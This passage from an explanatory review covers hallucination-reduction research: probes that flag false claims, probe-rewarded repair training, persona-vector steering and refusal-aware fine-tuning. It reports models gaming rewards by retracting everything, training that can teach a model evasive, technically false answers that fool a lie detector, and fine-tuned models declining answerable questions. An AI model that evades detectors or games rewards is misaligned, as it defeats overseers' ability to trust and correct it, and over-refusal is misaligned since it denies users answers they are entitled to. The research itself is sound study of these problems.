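The same kind of probe did much better on TriviaQA, where it caught 95% of Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers while flagging only 10% of the correct ones, partly because its training data included TriviaQA questions. SimpleQA also selects for obscure facts, and the activations for a weakly learned fact may resemble those for a guess. Any token in a SimpleQA response could also trigger an abstention, whereas the TriviaQA test scored only the answer itself.

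Obeso and colleagues did not try withholding SimpleQA answers based on a simpler signal, such as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which requires no probe. On TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, entropy had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe and 0.97 for the LoRA probe. The probes had a clearer lead on the 70B model and on long answers, where the alternatives were much weaker.

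They also noticed that, in a few examples, adapters trained with little restraint and only to detect false entities unintentionally made the model more cautious. For instance, Llama-3.3-70B still named the wrong referee for a match but added that it could not confirm the name. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that training with a probe might change what a model writes as well as what a monitor can catch.

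### From a flagged claim to a repair

Withholding works poorly for long answers, because one doubtful date is not a good reason to discard a whole biography. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire instead trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, to repair the doubtful claim. They took their prompts from LongFact++.

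Before training, Prasad and colleagues needed examples of good and bad repairs. Gemma wrote about 77,000 answers, and Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted nearly 5 million checkable claims from them, about 65 per answer. Gemini then checked each claim twice by web search and found 23% unsupported. The researchers had Gemma reconsider each of these 1.1 million claims, and Gemini graded the results. Gemma kept 39% of the claims, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions.

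They used these labels to train four probes, which take part in each round of training as follows:

1. **Locate the claim.** Gemma writes an answer. One probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it, which divides the answer into separate claims.
2. **Classify it.** Another probe reads the activations across the whole claim and estimates the probability that it is false. Claims that score at least 0.7 can go on to the next step.
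3. **Reconsider it.** In a separate context, Gemma chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short passage to that effect. It makes 32 attempts at each claim.
4. **Score the attempts.** A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each attempt. One probe on the copy's activations estimates the probability that a correction succeeded, and another does the same for retractions.
5. **Update the model.** Reinforcement learning makes attempts that scored above the average for their claim more likely, and the others less likely.

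The reward also depends on qualities that the probes don't measure. The frozen Gemma checks whether each attempt is readable and specific. An unreadable attempt earns −0.2, and a vague one earns nothing, as does standing by the claim. A correction that passes these checks earns the probe's estimate *p*, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95, with a lower cap if it is less specific than the original claim. A retraction earns

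0.65 × clip(*p* − *λ*)

where "clip" applies the same limits and *λ* is a penalty that changes during training. After each step, *λ* increases by 0.2(*r* − 0.4), where *r* is the share of repairs that are retractions. The penalty therefore grows whenever retractions exceed 40% of repairs.

Without such a penalty, the model could earn steady rewards by retracting everything, because admitting doubt is easier than supplying the right fact. Even with the penalty, Gemma initially favored retraction over correction. After 60 steps, it correctly retracted about 50% of the false claims that the probe caught but fixed only 2.6%, down from 4.2% before training. By step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

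The probes can also run when people use the model. When the classifier flags a claim, the system leaves the claim in place and inserts Gemma's repair straight after it, and Gemma continues from there. In one example, Gemma credits Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, then stops to check and corrects the number to seven. In a version that uses more compute, called best-of-32, Gemma writes 32 repairs, and the system picks the most common action among them and inserts the highest-scoring repair of that kind.

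### What makes up the 58% reduction

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system, with best-of-32, reduced hallucination by 58%. They count the unsupported claims in each answer, subtract those that the model later corrects or retracts, and add any correct claims that it wrongly disputes. The 58% figure can't be compared with a hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

The original Gemma averaged 17.5 false claims per answer. The trained model averaged 15.8 with no probes running, a reduction of 10%. Inserting repairs as it wrote lowered the average to 9.6, a further 35 percentage points, mostly because the text after each repair contained fewer false claims. The model corrected about 3.1 of those 9.6 claims but wrongly disputed about 0.9 correct ones, which leaves a net 7.4 and accounts for the last 13 points.

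The next table divides the reduction in the same way for four versions of the system, in percentage points.

| Version | Trained model alone | Effect of repairs on later text | Repairs themselves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma, repairs inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Trained Gemma, repairs kept separate | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained Gemma, repairs inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| Trained Gemma, repairs inserted, best-of-32 | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

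More than half of the headline reduction did not require reinforcement learning. The original Gemma achieved a 31% reduction when probes flagged its claims and it could insert its own repairs, even though most of those repairs failed. Training added about 26 points, and best-of-32 sampling added between one and two.

The 10% is the only part of the reduction that remains if a developer runs the trained model without the probes, so it is the figure to compare with methods that change only the model, such as refusal-aware fine-tuning. Training rewarded the repairs and not the original answers, so this 10% is a by-product of practice at repairing claims.

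The effect on later text is the largest part and the least understood. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own account of the work, offers two explanations. An early correction may stop the model from building further claims on a mistake, and seeing corrections may make it more careful in general. Prasad and colleagues did not try inserting repairs at random places or inserting generic warnings, so it is unclear how much this effect depends on the probes finding the right claims.

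The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the reduction in false claims doesn't come simply from writing less. With repairs inserted, the number of checkable claims fell to 59.1, but false claims fell by more, so claims not judged false rose from about 46 to 49.5. Some of those claims may come from the repairs themselves.

With repairs inserted, 85% of the claims the classifier flagged were false (its precision), but it caught only 56% of all false claims (its recall). The trained model corrected 22% of the false claims caught, retracted 36%, and failed to do either for the remaining 42%. So the system corrected only about 12% of all the false claims in these answers. Retraction works like a late abstention, because it warns the reader without supplying the missing information.

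Training also removed a safeguard against the classifier's errors. When the classifier wrongly flagged a correct claim, the original Gemma maintained the claim about 38% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. This was predictable because the reward gives nothing for maintaining a claim. The trained model disputes nearly everything the classifier flags, including about one correct claim per answer. This is the counterpart of over-refusal in long answers.

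A bad correction sometimes derails the rest of an answer. In an answer about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly wrote that it knew of no such case, then repeatedly retracted its own statements about it. Prasad and colleagues saw such derailments in about 3% of answers.

On nine of ten standard benchmarks, the trained model scored within about one point of the original, but on MMLU it fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Some of these tests may not be sensitive enough to detect damage. The original Gemma scored only 23.3% on the MATH benchmark in this setup, although Google reports 83.8% for the same model. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting and answer extraction may explain such gaps. If the setup fails to recognise many correct answers, it could also miss a real decline. In a separate comparison of about 1,000 pairs of long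 answers without repairs, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so training had little effect on the general quality of long answers.

### One grader and no comparable rival

All these results come from one 12-billion-parameter model and one family of prompts, which ask for as many specific details as possible. Users rarely ask for answers with more than 60 checkable claims, and a model might respond differently to a short question or a supplied document.

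Gemini 2.5 Pro both labeled the training data for the probes and graded the final results, using the same instructions and search tools. If Gemini tends to reject true claims about obscure topics, for instance, the probes will learn to flag those claims, and removing them will be scored as progress. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but do not report how often they agreed with Gemini. Claude produced similar labels for Obeso and colleagues, and those contained enough errors to make an independent grader worthwhile. The improvement is too large to dismiss as grading noise, but its exact size is uncertain.

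The researchers did not test a rival training method under comparable conditions. In an earlier version of the project, they rewarded Gemma based on its own written judgments of its corrections, and it began to hallucinate more. They also tried fine-tuning it on the labelled corrections, which raised the share of successful corrections by only about 2% to 4%. They did not repeat either experiment with the final setup, and they did not test refusal-aware fine-tuning or rewards computed from the model's outputs or from documents. The results show that a reward based on probes can work, but not that it works better than these alternatives.

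The best evidence that the activations contain information the model doesn't use comes from a test without any training. For each false claim the classifier caught, the original Gemma wrote 256 repairs. When the probes chose among them, 34% of the claims were corrected or properly retracted, compared with 22% when Gemma rated its own repairs from 1 to 10 and 17% with a single attempt. Goodfire suggests that a model may not use what its activations encode because it treats the task as closer to fiction than to factual recall, because its earlier training rewarded confident prose, or because the parts that check facts have little influence on the parts that write.

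The main argument for the method is therefore its lower cost. Scoring repairs with probes for the first 300 training steps took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors, which cost $3,818 at $2.40 per processor per hour. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost $344,064, at 32,768 repairs per step and $35 per thousand searches. Goodfire gives about $2,500 for the whole training run, which is inconsistent with $3,818 for scoring alone, but the probes are far cheaper by either figure.

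This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels. Gemini checked nearly 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 repairs. At the same price, with one search charge per request, this work would cost roughly $60,000. With that added, the first training run costs about a fifth as much as the estimate for a searching judge, instead of about a ninetieth. Further runs on the same model could reuse the probes, so the saving would grow with each run.

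### Whether training spoils the probe

A common objection to optimising a model against a probe is that doing so can make the probe unreliable. A probe works because certain activations tend to accompany false claims in the text that a model normally writes. Reinforcement learning reinforces any change that raises the score, including changes that break this connection. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, those activations may shift until the probe classifies false claims as true. The model would then still hallucinate, but the probe would no longer detect the false claims.

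Prasad and colleagues guard against this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the model. Changes in the trained model's activations cannot affect the score, so it can earn a higher reward only by writing different text. They also penalise text that departs too far from what a reference version of the model would write.

They then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. The probes chose the best of 32 repairs, once using the frozen copy's activations and once using the trained model's. Either way, about 55% of the caught false claims were corrected or retracted. Without inserted repairs, the classifier, which training did not optimise against directly, caught about 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards.

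This is good evidence that the activations kept their meaning, but it can't rule out misleading text. The model might learn a style of correction that scores well whether or not it is accurate, and the probes would then score it too highly on both sets of activations. Gemini also rated the repairs as better, which is evidence against this. The share of caught false claims that the model repaired in a single attempt rose from 17% to 52%. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so if Gemini wrongly accepts a repair, the probes could well score it too highly too.

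*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes training in which a lie detector helps shape a model's responses. Some responses from a trained model were technically false but used evasive wording or partial truths, and the detector gave them much lower lie scores. The study concludes that such training is safest when the detector is accurate and the model is strongly constrained to stay close to an honest reference model. Prasad and colleagues' setup has a version of both safeguards, but they trained for only 360 steps and acknowledge that further optimisation might lead the model to evade the probes.

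A small robotics experiment found that a promising internal signal can fail as a reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports tests on Octo-Base, a model that controls simulated robots. In a small pilot, some of the model's sparse autoencoder features were associated with success at a task. The researchers then had the model propose several short sequences of actions and picked the one that most strongly activated these features. The selected sequences scored well above randomly chosen ones on these features, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choices. It succeeded in all four when the model acted normally.

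The robot result comes from only four episodes, and the researchers didn't train the model on the signal. Goodfire also trained its reward probes on hundreds of thousands of graded repairs, a better starting point than features that happened to accompany success. Still, the robot result is a reason to judge a reward by the outcome it is meant to improve, since a probe score can rise without any improvement in that outcome.

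*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) proposes extending the idea to retrieval, using internal signals as a reward for training a system that answers from documents. Such a system is useful for testing the objection, because a grader can compare the answer with the supplied text instead of relying on another model's knowledge.

### Persona vectors

Developers can also use probes to prevent training from making a model hallucinate more. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced a related tool called persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process can extract a persona vector from a written description of the trait. The process takes the model's average activations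 when it shows the trait and subtracts those when it doesn't, much as Itai and colleagues did to find abstention directions. A developer can then use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present, or subtract it while the model runs to suppress the trait.

Developers can also add the hallucination vector during fine-tuning, a method called preventative steering. Some training data makes a model more likely to fabricate. If the added vector already pushes the activations in that direction, training does less to build the same tendency into the weights. The developer then removes the vector, ideally leaving a model that has learned the rest of the data without learning to fabricate.

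In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open-weight models. They fine-tuned each on data that encourages hallucination, with and without the vector, and did the same for sycophancy. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. They also measured how often harmful requests from the HarmBench test succeeded. The table shows the results for hallucination at the strongest setting.

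| Model | Hallucination trait score with steering | Successful HarmBench attacks, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals of harmful requests than on hallucination. Standard checks would not have detected this, since the models' text stayed coherent and their MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of tests. Tang and colleagues think that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that steering partly counteracted this. Steering against sycophancy affected safety less and sometimes reduced it. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the success rate of HarmBench attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9%.

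More refusals of harmful requests are welcome, but Tang and colleagues did not measure whether the models also refused more harmless requests. The models may have done so, since Itai and colleagues found that the directions for admitting ignorance and for refusing harmful requests share a component. Each result also comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise.

Subtracting the vector while the model runs gave lower trait scores, below 6% on every model. The two methods are not directly comparable, though, because Tang and colleagues tested subtraction on the original models, which had never learned from the harmful data and had low scores to begin with. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the hallucination vector at the strongest setting also reduced the coherence score to 40%.

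Preventative steering undid less than half of the rise in the hallucination trait that fine-tuning caused, so it may be better to remove examples that encourage fabrication from the training data before fine-tuning. A persona vector could in principle also help find these examples, by measuring how far each one moves a model's activations toward hallucination, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

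## Fine-tuning models to say they do not know

A developer can rewrite training examples that encourage fabrication instead of deleting them. In refusal-aware fine-tuning, the developer asks the model many questions with known answers, replaces the answers to the questions the model gets wrong with an admission of ignorance, and fine-tunes the model on both these and the questions it got right. The finished model needs no probes, steering or retrieved documents when people use it.

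### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested this procedure on base models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. One dataset, ParaRel, has short factual questions such as "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?" Each model answered every training question once. The main version of R-Tuning then trains the model on the correct answer to every question, adding "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. A variant called R-Tuning-R teaches the model to abstain by replacing the answer to each question it got wrong with a phrase such as "It is not known".

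The table compares R-Tuning-R with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on the correct answer to every question. The model is LLaMA-13B, and the new topics are parts of ParaRel that Zhang and colleagues kept out of training. The last three columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Questions | Training | Answered | Correct among answered | Correct, of all | Wrong, of all | Net score |
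|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same topics | Ordinary | 100% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 33.5% | 33 |
| Same topics | R-Tuning-R | 44.0% | 87.1% | 38.3% | 5.7% | 33 |
| New topics | Ordinary | 100% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 58.2% | −16 |
| New topics | R-Tuning-R | 30.2% | 76.1% | 23.0% | 7.2% | 16 |

On familiar topics, R-Tuning-R removed five sixths of the wrong answers, but it also removed so many correct ones that the net score did not change. It did much better on new topics, where the ordinary model was usually wrong, so abstaining lost fewer correct answers.

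Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. R-Tuning-R made LLaMA-13B decline at least 99% of them, while the ordinary model declined between 2% and 12%, even though its prompt allowed it to decline. Some of this success probably comes from a general reluctance to answer, because these tests contained no answerable questions and R-Tuning-R also declined 70% of the answerable questions on new ParaRel topics.

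In the main version of R-Tuning, the model always gives an answer, and its stated certainty contributes to a confidence score that developers can use to filter answers. On new ParaRel topics, this score ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than ordinary fine-tuning did with LLaMA-13B (an average precision of 77.3%, compared with 64.1%), but slightly worse with LLaMA-7B (74.6%, compared with 78.1%).

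### Why unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess

Ordinary fine-tuning can itself teach a model to hallucinate. Suppose the training data ask where an obscure footballer was born, and the model never learned this. Nothing in its activations connects the name with the right town, so training can't easily make it produce that town. Training can still reduce the error by making the model produce the name of some plausible town. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

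*P*ᵤ = argmin over *P* of Σ *L*(*P*, *s*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, *s*ᵢ is the target response for example *i*, and *L* is the training loss. *P* is a single distribution of responses that the model uses for all of these examples, whatever the question. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a fine-tuned model falls back on *P*ᵤ whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly from A to D. The trained model favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C, regardless of the right answer.

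They then made three versions of a TriviaQA training set, measuring how unfamiliar each question was by how many of 12 sampled answers the original model got wrong. The model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The model trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions increasingly abstained instead. The third version had just as many "I don't know" answers but placed them at random, and the model trained on it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So teaching a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer requires labels that match what it knows.

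This result fits the evidence from the "can't answer" circuit that fine-tuning builds on a signal of familiarity the model already has.

### The "I don't know" datasets

A single answer is a rough test of whether a model knows a fact, because the model may know it and still answer wrongly, or guess correctly. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, therefore sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-2-7B-chat and counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. They trained the model to respond to known questions with one of its own correct answers, and to the rest with a statement that the question was beyond its knowledge.

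By this standard, 45.1% of the test questions counted as known. The table gives the results as percentages of all test questions. The "truthful" score adds correct answers to abstentions on unknown questions.

| Method | Correct | Abstained, unknown | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the dataset | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 |

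After fine-tuning, the model answered only 6.0% of the test questions incorrectly, but another 19.2% were questions it knew and declined to answer. These made up about 43% of the questions it knew. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the other, reduced these unnecessary abstentions. For each known question, Cheng, Sun and colleagues paired a correct answer with a less preferred "I don't know", which trained the model directly not to abstain on questions it could answer.

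The labels also need to be based on what the model being trained knows. When Cheng, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on labels based on what Mistral-7B knew, Llama's abstentions on questions it knew the answer to rose from 19.2% to 27.7% of all test questions. Labels from Baichuan2-7B raised them to 36.4%. These datasets also contained more "I don't know" answers, which probably accounts for part of the increase.

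Because the threshold is strict, the truthful score misses some over-refusal. A question that the model gets right nine times out of ten is classed as unknown, so abstaining on it counts as a success. A lower threshold made the fine-tuned model give more correct answers but reduced its truthful score.

### Conflicting and outdated labels

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, attribute over-refusal to two faults in the labels. The first, static conflict, arises when similar questions get opposite labels. For example, a model may know the capital of one small country but not of another, although the two questions produce nearly the same activations. Training it to answer one and decline the other can lead it to decline both. Zhu and colleagues found many such pairs, with almost parallel activations.

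Labels can also become outdated during training, a problem the researchers call dynamic conflict. Fine-tuning often helps a model use knowledge it already has, so the model may become able to answer a question that is still labelled as one to decline. To measure this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well and then tested it again. It improved on 69% of the MMLU questions on which it had been doing badly.

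That figure overstates the problem, because the researchers measured performance on MMLU by the probability of the right option and counted any increase as an improvement. On TriviaQA, where they used the share of ten answers that were correct, only 12% of such questions improved. The ParaRel results are better evidence of outdated labels. LLaMA-13B answered 41.5% of the questions on familiar topics correctly before fine-tuning and 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. After R-Tuning-R, it answered only 44.0% of them, close to the share it had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

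Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, removes suspect examples before the main training:

1. Sample the model's answers to measure how often it is right on each question and how certain it is.
2. Fine-tune a trial copy on the questions it knows best, then measure again.
3. Discard the failed questions on which the trial copy did no worse than before, since it may be learning to answer them.
4. Keep the correctly answered questions with the highest certainty and the remaining failures with the lowest, and relabel those failures "I don't know".

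The next table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. "Plain" means relabelling every failed question, as in R-Tuning-R. Zhu and colleagues report the correct and wrong answers. The abstentions are the remainder, and the net scores are derived from these figures.

| Test | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Original | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 34 |
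| | Instruction only | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 33 |
| | Plain | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 42 |
| | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 44 |
| TriviaQA | Original | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 34 |
| | Instruction only | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% | 33 |
| | Plain | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 32 |
| | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 33 |
| Natural Questions | Original | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% | −19 |
| | Instruction only | 31.1% | 38.6% | 30.3% | −8 |
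| | Plain | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% | −8 |
| | CRaFT | 19.0% | 27.5% | 53.5% | −9 |

CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal, yet it abstained more than plain relabelling and gave fewer correct answers in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. It improved the ratio of wrong answers removed to correct answers lost, but only on some tests. On MMLU, it reduced the share of wrong answers by 12 points and the share of correct ones by 10.6 points. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, telling the original model that it could say "I don't know" achieved about the same net score as either kind of fine-tuning.

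Zhu and colleagues prefer a score of their own, which amounts to

*c* − *i* × (*c*₀ / *i*₀)

where *c* and *i* are the percentages of correct and wrong answers after the change, and *c*₀ and *i*₀ are those of the original model. Withholding answers by coin toss scores zero, which makes this a good test of whether abstentions are selective. CRaFT scored 21.5 on TriviaQA, compared with 18.8 for plain relabelling and 12.0 for the instruction. The penalty for a wrong answer, however, is whatever ratio of correct to wrong answers the original model had. For Llama-3 it is 2.0 on TriviaQA and 0.7 on Natural Questions, for reasons unrelated to how much harm an error does.

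Over-refusal does not explain every lost correct answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, with no relabelling, cut Llama-3's correct answers from 66.8% to 55.0%. This drop is more than half as large as the one from plain relabelling, which suggests that fine-tuning with relabelling damaged the model's recall as well as making it cautious.

To separate the two effects, researchers need to know what the fine-tuned model would have answered. The usual method, set out in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), counts a question as known if the model answered it correctly before training. In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues instead ask the model for a best guess after every abstention. If the guess is correct, the model had withheld a correct answer. This method tests the model after fine-tuning, although a model trained heavily to decline might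 not make a serious attempt.

Newer methods continue to refine the labels. *GRAIT* (2025) gives more weight to "I don't know" examples that would teach the model to decline questions it can't answer without also declining ones it can. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) uses interpretability to improve abstention training, choosing the training data based on the model's internal representations.

### Transfer to new questions

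Zhang and colleagues called abstention a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, but later evidence is less encouraging. Cheng, Sun and colleagues tested their TriviaQA-trained models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Fine-tuning gave a truthful score of 69.9%, compared with 61.5% for the instruction alone. But 75.4% of these questions counted as unknown under their threshold, so a model that always abstained would have scored 75.4%, more than any method they tried. By Zhu and colleagues' own measure, CRaFT with Llama-3 scored only 0.4 on Natural Questions, hardly better than chance.

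*When Silence Is Golden* (2026), a small study, fine-tuned models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on questions whose answers change over time. This led to more correct abstentions on other subjects as well. Reinforcement learning made the models overconfident on those other subjects, and the paper concludes that abstention is hard to transfer.

Learned abstention can also depend on an instruction in the prompt. In an experiment from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed this instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt.

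### What later training does to abstention

Developers often fine-tune a model for another purpose after training it to abstain, and this can undo the abstention training. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The model became much less likely to say it did not know. Yet probes trained on the original model's activations could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions when applied to the fine-tuned model, and about 60 steps of refusal-aware fine-tuning restored much of the lost abstention. They conclude that the model still recognised what it did not know but had stopped saying so.

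Their detailed results show that the quick recovery came mostly from the models declining more questions overall. They tested models fine-tuned on HotpotQA and on medical questions, each with five sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. In eight of these ten tests, refusal-aware fine-tuning narrowed the gap between how often the model declined unanswerable questions and how often it declined answerable ones. Shi, Wang and colleagues widened the gap in eight of the ten tests with a method that finds the neurons most important for abstention and least important for the new task, and resets those that fine-tuning changed most.

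Training for reasoning has a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made models worse at abstaining, even though post-training as a whole had improved abstention on most kinds of question. Shi, Zhao and Song (*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, 2025) found that training on mathematics problems could cut abstention on unanswerable questions by more than 80%. They then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded the model for declining to answer them.

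With this change, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after the standard training, although all its training problems were mathematical. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 90% to 85%. Every factual question in the test was unanswerable, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned to recognise gaps in its knowledge or to decline most factual questions.

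The order of training may matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that teaching models to admit ignorance before teaching them to refuse harmful requests preserved their general ability. The reverse order substantially reduced both general ability and correct answers.

### What newer models add

*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine retrieved documents with what they learned in training, is the clearest recent test of over-refusal. It compares three models fine-tuned to abstain with the models they started from. Abstain-R1 3B still attempted at least 78.7% of the answerable questions, but Trust-Align 3B and 7B attempted fewer than half. Trust-Align 3B's correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions and was right on 52.2% of those attempts, barely more than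 the original model's 50.3%. Trust-Align 7B's accuracy on the questions it attempted fell slightly, from 60.5% to 57.4%. So neither Trust-Align model was selectively declining the answerable questions it would have got wrong. *DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning moves a model along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off itself.

Newer models also abstain far more readily without special training, so fine-tuning has a higher baseline to beat. Zong and colleagues told several models to say "I don't know" when uncertain and tested them on PopQA, which emphasises obscure facts. The share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 29%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 22%. But the model also withheld 53% of the answers it got right when forced to guess. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite withheld only 16% of its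 correct answers, but it also withheld fewer than half of its wrong ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered almost nothing, although it had answered three quarters of Zhu and colleagues' TriviaQA questions when given a similar instruction.

It is now easy to get a model to abstain, but harder to get it to abstain on the right questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used labelled answers to train a separate selector instead of changing how Qwen3-14B responds. The selector is a small adapter that estimates whether a proposed answer is correct. The system shows the answer only if the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, so a developer can make the system more or less cautious by changing the threshold, without retraining.

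On TriviaQA, the system answered 30.9% of questions when it used the selector, compared with 20.2% when it used the original model's calibrated confidence. The selector also reduced the share of those answers that were wrong, from 23.0% to 14.5%. On Natural Questions, the selector again beat the original confidence score, but the system would still have scored higher under Terven and colleagues' rule if it had abstained every time.

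## Rewards for abstention and calibrated confidence

Whether a model scores better by abstaining than by guessing depends on the scoring rule, and most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why hallucinations persist after post-training. They also explain why a model trained only to predict text makes such errors.

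### Errors from pretraining

Kalai and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

To explain such errors, they compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Imagine a test made up half of true statements from the training text and half of plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test if it accepts every statement to which it assigns a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

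error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test misjudged) − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the chance that the model generates an error, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text.

For birthdays, both subtracted terms are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |*V*| / |*E*| is close to zero. Pretraining keeps *δ* small because a model that gave too much or too little probability to the accepted statements could reduce its training loss by rescaling their probabilities. A model that knows nothing about a group of people's birthdays will get close to half of the test wrong, so the formula gives an error rate near 100%.

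The number of facts in this position depends on how often they appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to predict how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, for example in an obituary, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate applies to facts that follow no pattern, which a model can only memorise.

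Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, answering two or three. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Models also repeat errors from their training text, which Kalai and colleagues leave out of their formula by assuming that the text has none.

Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But it would be a poor model of its training text, and pretraining optimizes for modeling that text well, so the errors have to be removed in post-training.

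### The threshold rule

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is right with probability *p* earns *p* points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so it should guess however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. On such tests, a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

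They propose a penalty for wrong answers, set by a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* shows that this is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The two *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

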